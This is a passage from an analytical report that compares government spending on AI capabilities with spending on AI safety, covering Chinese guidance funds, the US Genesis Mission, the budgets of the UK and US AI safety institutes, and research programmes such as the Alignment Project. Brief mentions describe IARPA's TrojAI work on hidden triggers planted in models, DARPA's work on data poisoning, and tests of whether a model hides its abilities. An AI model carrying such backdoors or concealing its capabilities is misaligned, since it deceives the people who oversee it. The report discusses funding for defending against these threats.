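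The $184bn averages $7.7bn a year over 24 years, though the early years probably had far less than the later ones. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, puts recent guidance-fund investment at about $16bn a year. That figure includes private capital and uses a broad definition of an AI-related company. Both estimates may count the full investment in a company that makes AI products and much else. The funds also receive shares in return, so the state may recover its money. This means neither figure is directly comparable with American research grants, which are not repaid.

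The evidence on Chinese central government research spending is weaker. Recorded Future's analysts looked at budgets for the national science foundation, three AI-focused institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a national AI research programme. They also found 2.4bn yuan ($327m) budgeted under headings linked to state key laboratories. They noted that about 29% of this would go to information technology if every laboratory got an equal share. That would be roughly $95m, only some of it for AI. From figures like these they estimated, with low confidence, that central AI research spending was "several billion USD annually", similar to spending on American civilian AI research. Their judgement that Chinese government-led funding probably exceeds that of US federal and state governments depends mainly on the guidance funds.

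### AI applied to science: the Genesis Mission

The largest American programme for AI in science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to begin "a new age of AI accelerated innovation and discovery" (White House, 2025). It started at the Department of Energy, which has built a shared platform for it. With one login, researchers can use commercial AI models, laboratory datasets and simulation tools without buying each separately, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.

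On 22 July 2026 the White House announced more than $5bn in "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). These include research awards, future funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. The White House did not break down the sum, but several agencies gave their own figures. Most of those in the table come from *3-Minute Read* (2026), a guest article by a government-relations adviser, published by UIDP, an association of universities and companies. The NASA figure comes from the American Institute of Physics' science-policy newsletter, *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Both sources give the number of agencies as 20.

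| Agency | Sum | Period and status |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War | over $200m | fiscal 2026, "on track" to be committed |
| Department of War | over $1.3bn | fiscal 2027, before Congress had passed that year's budget |
| National Institutes of Health | over $1.2bn | partly obligated in fiscal 2026, partly planned for fiscal 2027 |
| National Science Foundation | $400m | network of remotely programmable laboratories, announced |
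| National Science Foundation | $83m | data-infrastructure awards, announced |
| National Science Foundation | up to $100m | prospective programme for AI-ready datasets |
| Department of Energy | $293m | call for research projects, March 2026 |
| NASA | over $100m | administrator's estimate for "the next few years" |

These total about $3.7bn, leaving at least $1.3bn unexplained. Earlier Energy Department commitments may account for some of that. According to GovConWire, the department committed over $320m in December 2025 for AI models, robotics and automated laboratories.

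#### How much is new money

Congress had appropriated about $300m for the Genesis Mission by July 2026, or 6% of the headline figure, according to UIDP. The president had requested another $1bn for the following year. The Department of Energy told applicants that the $293.76m for the first research call came from "prior and current fiscal year funds" and that later funding would depend on Congress.

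The other agencies are using money they already have or hope to get. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the $5bn would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. At the same hearing, members cited a report in *Nature* that about $1.5bn of the Foundation's money was being redirected to White House initiatives such as Genesis. Kratsios referred questions about the allocation to the Foundation. The president had proposed cutting the Foundation's budget from about $8.8bn to $4.0bn. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that the first $300m was "a good thing to do" but he worried about it coming alongside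 such a cut.

An agency that moves $100m from ordinary chemistry to AI-driven chemistry raises capability investment by $100m without raising its total spending. If it only relabels chemistry projects that already used machine learning, neither figure changes. The National Institutes of Health described its $1.2bn as "aligned with" the mission's health challenges, which could cover both redirected money and relabelled projects. The $5bn is therefore an upper limit on the capability investment the announcement added, and $300m is too low an estimate if agencies redirected other research towards AI.

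#### The 278 projects

The Energy Department also named 278 research projects on the day of the announcement. AIP reports that just over $250m from the department's budget was for these awards, about a twentieth of the $5bn that some readers thought was for them. Skinner, writing for a technology-development organisation, described the awards as "sharing up to $5 billion". The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 168 projects led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits. It adds that selection for negotiations is not a commitment to provide funding, so in July the $250m had been allocated but not yet obligated.

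The largest project will use AI to build and run nuclear facilities, and will cost $60m over three years. That leaves an average of about $700,000 for each of the others, which fits the $500,000 to $750,000 that Liu gives for a first-phase award. In the autumn the department added six small projects and twelve larger second-phase ones. The twelve are worth $159m, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. The two rounds come to about $409m, well above the $293.76m available. The larger projects run for three years, so their totals probably include money that Congress has not yet appropriated.

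Private contributions are separate and do not belong in public AI investment. The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800m in commitments from the mission's partners, though some of these commitments may be goods and services. Google offered $40m in AI usage and cloud credits, according to AIP, and Rozen (2026) reports for Reuters that Microsoft's computing credits are worth $40m over three years.

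#### Does any of it pay for AI assurance?

In July the White House described 18 scientific challenges, from childhood cancer to the design of weapons components. None is about AI safety or AI assurance, which means testing and checking an AI system to see whether people can rely on it. Several concern other kinds of safety. The $60m nuclear project is meant to make plants safer, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will lead one on storing nuclear waste safely, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Another challenge uses AI to detect biological threats early, which might help against someone who used AI to make a pathogen, but its purpose is biodefence in general.

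The Genesis Mission projects include some testing of AI. First-phase teams must rigorously evaluate whether their AI methods speed up discovery or improve predictions, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). This mainly tests usefulness, though a team that checked predictions carefully could also find out when a model fails. The Department of Energy has also released software with tools for building, evaluating and improving AI systems. Nobody has published a spending figure for any of this work, so the Genesis Mission adds no identifiable amount to safety spending, although the true amount is probably a little above zero.

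### A test for what to include

An item can be counted as capability investment if the government spent the money only because it wanted to make AI more capable or more widely used. If it would have spent the same amount without that aim, the item is excluded. If it would have spent a smaller amount, only the difference counts.

Most of the subsidy for Intel's factories fails this test. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, largely because it wanted chip supplies that did not depend on factories in Asia. It would probably have subsidised Intel's factories without any interest in AI. A subsidy for a new factory designed for AI chips would pass the test. Japan's plan, which names AI and chips together, probably pays for factories of both kinds.

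The AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge pass the test, because the request describes them as AI machines and Gil has argued for more public AI computing. The £750m Edinburgh supercomputer is a mixed case, because British scientists have long had a national supercomputer for work such as climate modelling and would have needed a replacement anyway. If the government would otherwise have spent £500m, to use an invented figure, on a machine with no role in AI, only the remaining £250m would count.

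A drug-discovery grant can pass or fail the test, depending on why the government funded it. If a biologist wins an ordinary health grant and uses machine learning to screen molecules, the grant fails, because the government wanted a drug and would have paid for another good method. A Genesis award for the same screening passes if the team had to build an AI workflow to get the award, because the programme exists to spread AI through science. The National Institutes of Health's $1.2bn may well include grants of both types, and only a grant-by-grant review could separate them.

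This test is weak because nobody can observe what a government would otherwise have done. Labels are poor evidence, because researchers have a reason to describe their work as AI when the government favours it. Buntz observes that people writing grant proposals can see that framing work around AI has White House support. A programme's history is better evidence. If it existed before anyone called it an AI programme, and its budget didn't grow when the label changed, most of its money probably fails the test.

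### Three definitions of capability investment

The narrow definition covers research and development whose main subject is AI, excluding safety research. In the United States, this means core AI minus its safety work. This definition is the easiest to calculate, but it leaves out nearly everything described in the preceding pages.

The middle definition includes all public money that passes the test, again excluding safety research. It adds AI for science, public AI computing, programmes to spread the use of AI, and the AI part of defence systems. Loans, guarantees and shares count only at their expected cost to taxpayers. This definition best matches the idea of spending *meant* to advance AI, but applying it takes the most judgement. NITRD's total for AI research lies between the narrow and middle definitions, since it includes AI work in other fields but few of the purchases.

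The wide definition adds spending that helps AI but mainly serves another purpose, such as general chip subsidies. It counts public loans, guarantees and shareholdings at face value. All three definitions exclude private money.

| Item | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for new AI training methods | All | All | All |
| AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge | None | All | All |
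| Genesis award for AI in fusion research | None | All | All |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | None | Extra cost due to AI | All |
| Ordinary drug grant that uses machine learning | None | None | AI part |
| Uncrewed military aircraft | None | Cost of autonomy | All |
| Subsidy for a general chip factory | None | None | All |
| State fund's shares in an AI company | None | Expected loss | Public money invested |

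Suppose a hypothetical country spends $20m on safety research, and its capability investment is $400m on the narrow definition, $1bn on the middle one and $5bn on the wide one. Its safety-to-capability ratio is then 5%, 2% or 0.4%. The choice of definition also affects comparisons between countries. Much of China's support consists of shareholdings that appear at full value only under the wide definition, whereas American research grants can count in full under the narrow one. A Chinese ratio on the wide definition would therefore differ greatly from an American ratio on the narrow one, even if the two governments treated safety the same way.

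## Budgets of the government AI safety institutes

Most AI safety institutes have their own budgets, so there is no need to estimate how much of a larger programme goes to safety. Even the best funded, the UK institute, has only about £66m a year, and the American institute gets $10m. Both figures need some explanation because the British government announces multi-year totals and American documents give four different figures for the American institute.

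### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In September 2026 an opinion column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, put the institute's annual budget at about £66m and said the government had given it £240m in 2025. The £240m would cover about 3.6 years at that rate, so it must be a multi-year settlement.

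The settlement probably dates from the Spending Review of June 2025, when the Treasury set departments' day-to-day budgets for the three years to March 2029 and their capital budgets for the four years to March 2030. £240m averages £80m a year over three years, or £60m over four. The £66m falls between the two, which would fit a budget that starts low and rises. However, a newspaper column is weak evidence for either figure.

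In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute "an additional £120 million" for testing, research and technical standards, as part of a package that also covers biosecurity and cyber defence. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reported the same sum after the Chancellor had delivered his Budget. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers. It is more likely to be a total than an annual amount, because the same announcement promises £10 million "per year" to study AI's effect on jobs but does not use those words for the £120 million.

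The £240m settlement and the £120m almost certainly cover overlapping periods. A settlement made in 2025 that lasts at least three and a half years will still fund the institute in 2027 and 2028, when the institute will probably spend much of the new money. The word "additional" suggests that the £120m comes on top of the settlement, but a £360m total would combine amounts for two periods that may start and end in different years.

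If the institute spends the £120m evenly over the two financial years from April 2027, its annual budget will rise from £66m to £126m. If it spends the money evenly over three years, the budget will rise to £106m. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120m to $161m. At that rate, the annual budget is now about $89m and would rise to between $142m and $169m.

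Parliament did not appropriate either sum specifically for the institute. Each year it votes money to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes the institute, and ministers have some freedom to move money within the department.

### Four figures for the American centre

For CAISI, the American institute, the periods are clear but the amounts vary between documents. The $10m figure comes from the explanatory statement that accompanies the fiscal 2026 appropriations act. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as providing at least $55m for NIST's AI work, of which "up to" $10m is for expanding that work through CAISI. Because the $10m is a maximum, NIST could have obeyed Congress while giving CAISI much less.

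The act is Division A of Public Law 119-74, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Federal Budget IQ notes that agencies must follow the explanatory statement as well as the act. CAISI received the full $10m, the same as in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Advocates tend to omit the words "up to". Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, for example, described the $10m as "allocated" in a letter to House appropriators (ARI, 2026).

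The $11m figure comes from NIST's fiscal 2027 request, which lists an "existing base" of that size for CAISI. A base is the previous year's funding adjusted for rising costs, but the adjustment is too small to turn $10m into $11m. It raised NIST's whole AI line by 1.7%, from $56.0m to $56.9m, and 1.7% of $10m is only $170,000. More likely, NIST put $56m into AI instead of the minimum $55m and gave the extra $1m to CAISI. The $10m for expansion may also have come on top of about $1m that CAISI already had.

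The figures of $27m and $28m describe the same request for fiscal 2027. In its budget document, NIST requests an increase of $16.053m, which would bring CAISI to $27m. The slides by Gates and Szakal show an increase of $17.0m, from $11.0m to $28.0m. This seems to be the growth of NIST's whole AI line, from $56.0m to $73.0m, all attributed to CAISI. According to the budget document, $947,000 of that growth would cover rising costs across all of NIST's AI work, so $27m is the better figure.

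The president requested only one programme increase for NIST, the expansion of CAISI. He asked for cuts to NIST's work on quantum technology, biotechnology, cybersecurity and other subjects.

Counting the whole $55m as safety spending would be too generous. The rest of the AI line pays for research on the reliability and security of AI systems, but NIST also uses the line to write standards that help industry adopt AI. Even CAISI's own money isn't purely for safety, because its remit is wider.

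### Where fiscal 2027 stands

Congress has not yet decided whether to pay for the expansion. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for the Commerce Department and the science agencies by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST $725m for its own research, $119m less than in fiscal 2026, according to the committee Democrats' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, which has no separate figure for CAISI. NIST could fund the full increase for CAISI from the $725m, but would have to cut its other research by slightly more than the president proposed.

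The Senate has only a draft bill, dated 12 November and marked for use by the Appropriations Committee and its staff in preparing for a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06bn for all the departments and agencies in the bill, compared with $80bn in the House version. Its introduction supports AI research at NIST in general terms.

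NIST is currently funded under a continuing resolution, a temporary spending law. President Trump signed it on 2 September, and it lasts until 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. By 30 November, the House had passed three of the 12 regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 and the Senate had passed none, so none had become law.

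Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains that the resolution largely keeps fiscal 2026 funding levels. For CAISI, that implies a rate of $10m a year, or about $2m for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) describes another stopgap as the most likely next step. The White House has reportedly suggested extending funding to 31 March, and some Democrats prefer February. If funding is extended to 31 March, half the fiscal year will pass before CAISI can count on money for the 34 new posts in the request. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so the final amount may differ from those in the House bill and the Senate draft.

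Congress is also considering a bill to establish CAISI in law. The House Science Committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reports that the bill would authorise $20m a year, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately before CAISI could spend it.

The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100m, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. In July Obernolte told Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that he still expected CAISI to need closer to $100m a year. Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources.

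### Institutes elsewhere, and the ranking of 2024

For most other countries, the figures date from when governments announced their institutes, and later budgets may have changed them. Canada announced C$50m over five years in 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing university research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, which had S$50m over five years from 2022. The EU has no separate institute, but the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for the most capable models, does similar testing. The office began with about €46.5m, which also paid for work on regulation and on promoting AI, so the figure overstates what the EU spent on safety.

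In late 2025 the Australian government announced A$29.9m for a new institute. If that covers four years, the usual span of an Australian budget, it comes to about A$7.5m a year. India's institute belongs to the "safe and trusted" part of the IndiaAI Mission. The government planned about ₹20.5 crore for that part over five years, an average of about ₹4 crore (roughly $0.5m) a year. As with the rest of the Mission, actual spending may be much lower than planned.

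Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, South Korea's is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and France's is a partnership of existing public organisations with no legal form of its own. Much of the cost of all three, such as salaries, is therefore likely to appear in the accounts of the host organisations. The dashes for these countries in the table below don't mean that they spend nothing.

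In September 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared the budgets that governments had announced. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* ranked the United States last in total funding, with at most $10m, behind the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore. France and Japan had not yet announced budgets, and South Korea and Australia were still planning their institutes. Because the totals covered different periods, the group also calculated annual amounts, and called US funding "middling at best" by that measure.

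The Commission had not specified how long the initial budget of the EU's AI Office would last, so the group assumed five years to get an annual amount. That gave the office €9.3m a year, about as much as the American institute. The comparison depends on this assumption, because a two-year budget would have given the office €23m a year, more than twice as much.

CAISI still gets $10m a year, while the British institute now gets almost nine times as much. The additional £120m alone would fund CAISI at its present level for 16 years. If the other governments have kept to their announced plans, the United States is roughly level with the EU and slightly ahead of Canada and Singapore in annual funding. The requested $27m would put the United States clearly in second place. Obernolte's $100m would take it past the UK's present budget, though probably not past the larger one the UK has promised.

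The table gives the best available annual figure for each institute. Dollar conversions for the EU, Canada, Singapore, Australia and India are rough and use exchange rates from around the time of each announcement.

| Institute | Yearly sum | Period | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66m ($89m) | Annual budget as of September 2026 | Government allocation | Mint |
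| UK, additional money | £40m–£60m ($54m–$81m) | Not stated; assumes two or three years from April 2027 | Announced | HM Treasury |
| US CAISI | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026; similar rate to 11 December 2026 | Ceiling set with an enacted appropriation | Federal Budget IQ |
| US CAISI, proposed | $27m | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | NIST |
| EU AI Office | About €9.3m ($10m) | Assumes five years | Initial budget | Commission's sum; period assumed by the Center for AI Policy |
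| Canada | C$10m ($7m) | Five years from 2024 | Announced | Government announcement |
| Singapore | S$10m ($8m) | Five years from 2022 | Announced | Government announcement |
| Australia | About A$7.5m ($5m) | Assumes four years | Announced | Government announcement |
| India | About ₹4 crore ($0.5m) | Five years from 2024 | Announced | Government plan for the Mission |
| Japan, South Korea, France | – | – | Costs at least partly in host bodies' budgets | – |

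### What an institute buys

NIST's request is unusually useful because it shows how CAISI would spend an extra $16m, by type of expense.

| Expense | $m | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay and benefits | 5.08 | 32% |
| Research and development contracts | 2.96 | 18% |
| Other services from companies and federal agencies | 2.71 | 17% |
| Equipment, its upkeep, and supplies | 2.44 | 15% |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | 1.92 | 12% |
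| Grants | 0.83 | 5% |
| Travel, transport and printing | 0.11 | 1% |
| Total | 16.05 | 100% |

Computing has no separate budget line. Hardware that CAISI buys would fall under equipment, while rented computing could fall under services or communications. Those three categories make up 44% of the increase, but they also cover many ordinary office costs, so 44% is an upper limit on computing's share.

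The staff money would pay for 34 posts, but NIST expects the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff in the first year because hiring takes time. The new posts include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. Only one post, an "AI standards architect", is specifically for standards. Most of the technical posts have salaries of $143,913 or $169,279, and Kratsios told the House committee that people with these skills could easily earn more at private companies. He wanted CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" instead of whole careers. If CAISI has to offer higher pay to recruit them, it will have less of the same budget left for testing.

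How much of this is research depends on whether testing counts. Developing a new way to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities is clearly research, but running an established test on the next model is closer to inspection, although it may reveal something new. NIST assigns $11m of the increase to rapid testing and $5m to research and the publication of evaluations. On a strict view that excludes rapid testing, about 31% of this money is for research.

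The share is much higher if all evaluation counts as research. About 25 of the 34 posts are for scientists, engineers and other specialists who would do or support the technical work, and the rest are for standards, IT, management and administration. If other expenses follow the same pattern, about 74% of the money supports research in this wider sense. A $10m budget would then include $3m to $7m of research, depending on the definition. The same percentages of the UK's £66m give a crude estimate of £20m to £49m, but the British institute may spend its money quite differently. It also funds outside researchers, for example through the Alignment Project, a grant programme.

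With the extra money, NIST expects CAISI to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve in 2029 instead of five. These targets exclude any testing whose results stay secret, which may be a large part of the work on cyber attacks and biological weapons.

### Staff and model access outside the budget

Institutes also use people and equipment that other organisations pay for. In November 2024 the American institute set up a task force on national security testing with experts from several other agencies, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. If the experts stay on their home agencies' payrolls, their salaries don't appear in the institute's budget. If five of them worked full time on testing AI models at the higher of the two salaries above, with benefits at the rate in NIST's request, they would cost about $1.2m, equal to 12% of CAISI's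 budget. This public spending on safety belongs in the comparison, but adding up institute budgets leaves it out.

Shared public computers can cause a larger error in the comparison. The British institute has had priority access to the AI Research Resource's supercomputers. Their cost appears in computing budgets, which the comparison normally counts as capability investment. When the institute uses those machines to test a model, the comparison understates safety spending and overstates capability spending by the same amount.

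Free access to models is different because a company bears the cost. By September 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the American institute evaluate their models, according to the Center for AI Policy. An institute that had to pay commercial prices for the same usage could run fewer tests, and unreleased models have no commercial price. The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the UK institute, will receive £100m from the government and up to £200m in model credits from the same two companies. The public total excludes these credits and the companies' credits for the Genesis Mission, although such support may greatly increase how much testing a public body can do.

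## Safety research paid for outside the institutes' own budgets

The institutes' combined budgets also leave out what other government agencies pay universities and companies to study AI safety. The main agencies are NSF, DARPA and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) in the United States, and UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, in the UK. On the most generous count below, American safety spending is about six times CAISI's budget, and British safety spending is more than 1.5 times the UK institute's budget.

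### American programmes

NSF planned to spend $20m on its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024. It expected to make about nine awards a year, with a limit of $800,000 for projects lasting up to three years and $1.5m for those lasting up to four. It later announced $10.9m for 11 projects. A team at the University of Virginia, for example, set out to stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic scenarios. Going by NSF's summaries, only two of the 11 projects are mainly about generative AI, and most of the others concern robots, vehicles, power grids and similar systems.

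The programme has closed, but its research continues. A four-year project from the second round, which had a January 2024 deadline, could run until 2028. NSF made these awards as standard grants, which it normally commits in full at the start, so the programme adds nothing to a count of obligations for fiscal 2026.

The nearest thing to a successor is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026, although NSF's *AI Forge* page does not mention the earlier programme. AI Forge will pay for university research on interpretability, control (making sure AI systems perform reliably) and robustness against attackers. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded research on defending against attackers, so the two programmes overlap only partly. DARPA's *AI Forge* page also presents the research as a way to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, and an NSF official said at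 the launch that the programme would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

Neither agency's page gives a total budget. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a notice on the web forum LessWrong, gives project funding as $750,000 to $3m, or sometimes more, for up to a year. *AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which hosts the programme's website, lists 15 research challenges. At those amounts, one project for each challenge would cost between $11m and $45m in total. The first funding cycle has closed, but the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

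DARPA also has several programmes of its own, but only Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) has a clear annual budget. ANSR combines neural networks with older systems that reason by explicit rules. Its researchers want AI that copes better with unfamiliar situations and supplies evidence that people can trust it, so the work serves both capabilities and safety. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), an article by a defence-market analyst, gives the programme's yearly funding from the Pentagon's budget book. Funding rose from $9.6m in fiscal 2023 to $19.0m in fiscal 2025, then dropped to $4.0m in the request for fiscal 2026, probably because the programme is almost complete.

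A newer DARPA programme, CLARA, has a similar aim. In February 2026 its manager held an information session on creating new foundations for AI that combines learning and reasoning with "high assurance" (Grosof, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, 2026). Another programme, SABER, develops ways to find security weaknesses in AI that the armed forces already use. DARPA gave BAE Systems a $3.9m contract for it (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026), though the whole programme presumably costs more.

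IARPA's TrojAI programme deals with hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, so that it behaves normally until it meets a particular input. In the second phase, researchers tried to remove the triggers. An official told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, that training a smaller model to imitate the larger one was a fairly reliable method. AFCEA's article gives no budget for TrojAI, which IARPA was then finishing. NITRD's total leaves out IARPA, so adding TrojAI to safety spending but not to the total would overstate the safety share.

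| Programme ($m) | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (planned) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | Closed to applicants; projects continue |
| DARPA ANSR | 9.6 | 14.0 | 19.0 | 4.0 (request) | Probably near completion |
| DARPA SABER (BAE contract only) | – | – | – | 3.9 | Running |
| DARPA CLARA | – | – | – | – | Starting in 2026 |
| DARPA and NSF AI Forge | – | – | – | – | First funding cycle closed |
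| IARPA TrojAI | – | – | – | – | Finishing |

A dash marks a missing figure, not zero spending. The known sums fall from $24.0m in fiscal 2024 to $7.9m in fiscal 2026, but that exaggerates any real decline because the two newest programmes have no figures.

### British programmes

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with just over £15m. New partners brought the total to £27m by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects in eight countries, about 7.5% of all applications.

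If the 60 projects share the whole £27m, the average grant is about £450,000. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at that average would have cost about £18m more. Some of them may have been too weak to fund, but the shortlist suggests there were enough plausible projects for a fund two-thirds larger.

The £27m is not a yearly budget. In February ministers said a second round would open in the summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says on its page for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It also describes the £27m there as already awarded, whereas the February announcements described it as available. If the newer description is right, the first round used up the fund.

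The institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants are much smaller. They fund research on protecting infrastructure and services, such as hospitals and financial markets, as organisations start to use AI in them. The institute chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The awards total at most £4m.

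ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with £59m. Its researchers are trying to build tools that use a mathematical model of the world to prove that an AI system's proposed actions stay within agreed limits on risk. ARIA's programmes usually last three to five years, so this one would spend about £12m to £20m a year.

UKRI's largest relevant grant is probably the £31m it gave in 2023 to Responsible AI UK, a research network led by the University of Southampton. The grant is worth about £8m a year over four years. The network covers social and ethical questions as well as technical ones, so only part of the money pays for safety research as defined here.

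### The EU and other countries

The EU pays for this work mainly through Horizon Europe, its general research programme. In 2024 the European Commission offered €15m for projects on robust and explainable AI, and more than three times as much, €50m, for capability work on extending large AI models to new kinds of data. The EU has also put about €7.5m into ELSA, a network of laboratories that has worked on safe and secure AI since 2022. Many other Horizon projects are presented as work on "trustworthy" AI, a term that can cover privacy and fairness as well as safety.

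The C$50m budget of Canada's AI safety institute already includes the country's main AI safety research programme. The government runs the programme through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, so listing it separately from the institute would count the same money twice. Singapore has a separate programme on online trust and safety, with S$50m over five years, or S$10m a year. It supports tools for detecting deepfakes and other harmful content, and only some of that work is about the misuse of AI.

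The Japan Science and Technology Agency has funded research on "trusted quality" AI since 2020, and South Korea's science ministry supports work on explainable, fair and robust systems. Both countries fund this work through wider research programmes, so calculating what either spends on safety each year would require adding up individual projects.

### Whose money, and how many times?

Companies and foundations often pay for part of a government programme. OpenAI supplied £5.6m of the Alignment Project's £27m, so at most £21.4m, or 79%, is public. The actual public share must be lower, because Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several foundations also support the project. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* names the backers but gives an amount only for OpenAI. Some of their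 support may be computing credits, which the project offers researchers along with cash.

In the United States, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant to NSF for research funded through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The $5m was probably part of the programme's planned $20m, because the call for proposals names Open Philanthropy as a partner and gives $20m as the total for all projects. That would leave taxpayers to provide $15m, compared with $20m of a $25m programme if the grant came on top.

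Two public bodies can also report the same grant. The UK institute ran the Systemic AI Safety Grants in partnership with UKRI. If each body includes the full cost in its safety spending, an analyst who adds their figures will count £4m as £8m. The Alignment Project poses the same risk on a larger scale, because UKRI and ARIA both support it. The institute's own contribution presumably comes from its £66m annual budget, so anyone who adds the project's £27m to that budget counts the contribution twice. The safest approach is to record each pound once, under the body whose budget it came from.

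Some grants go to researchers abroad. The UK institute's announcement describes three Alignment Project grants in detail, and North American researchers lead all of them. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another to economists at Yale and MIT, and the third to a team at Stanford. Each grant is worth at most £1m, so the three could total up to £3m. Any British money in them is British public spending. A study that sorted grants by the researchers' location would credit the same grants to Canada and the United States, so adding its figures to a count based on who paid would count them twice.

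The Alignment Project also receives money from public bodies in Canada and Australia, and their contributions belong in those countries' totals. NSF's programme is easier to assign to one country because only institutions in the United States could apply.

### Yearly totals for the United States and the UK

The totals below include each institute's whole budget, although some of it pays for work other than research. The American figures are for fiscal 2026 and include the BAE contract in full, because its length is unclear. The British figures are for a typical year around 2026, with each programme's funding spread evenly over its likely length.

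| Item | Low | High | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States ($m)** | | | |
| CAISI | 10.0 | 10.0 | Whole budget |
| Rest of NIST's AI work | – | 46.0 | Enacted funding, including standards work |
| DARPA SABER | 3.9 | 3.9 | BAE contract only |
| DARPA ANSR | – | 4.0 | Requested; dual-purpose |
| **US total** | **14** | **64** | |
| **United Kingdom (£m)** | | | |
| AI Security Institute | 66.0 | 66.0 | Whole budget |
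| ARIA Safeguarded AI | 11.8 | 19.7 | £59m over five years or three |
| Alignment Project | – | 10.7 | £21.4m over two years |
| Responsible AI UK | – | 7.8 | £31m over four years |
| **UK total** | **78** | **104** | |

The low British total leaves out the Alignment Project, on the assumption that its public money comes from budgets already counted. The high total includes the project, on the assumption that none of its public money has already been counted and that only OpenAI's £5.6m is private. Both assumptions are extreme, so the true UK figure probably lies between the two totals.

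The American range is less reliable because many programmes have no published budget. AI Forge alone would raise the high total from $64m to about $109m if it paid for one $3m project on each of its 15 challenges in a single year. For fiscal 2024, the latest year with final figures for all federal AI research, the same approach gives $17.5m to $76m. The low figure combines CAISI's $10m with three-quarters of the $10m NSF planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The high figure includes all of NIST's AI research, the full $10m from NSF and the $14m for ANSR.

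At the exchange rate used for the institutes, the British range is about $104m to $140m, so even the low British total is well above the high American one. But the American totals leave out safety research that NSF supports through its ordinary grants. If 5% of NSF's spending on AI research in fiscal 2024 went to safety work, counting it would add $41m for that year and bring the high American total to about $117m, within the British range.

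## Deciding which grants count as safety research

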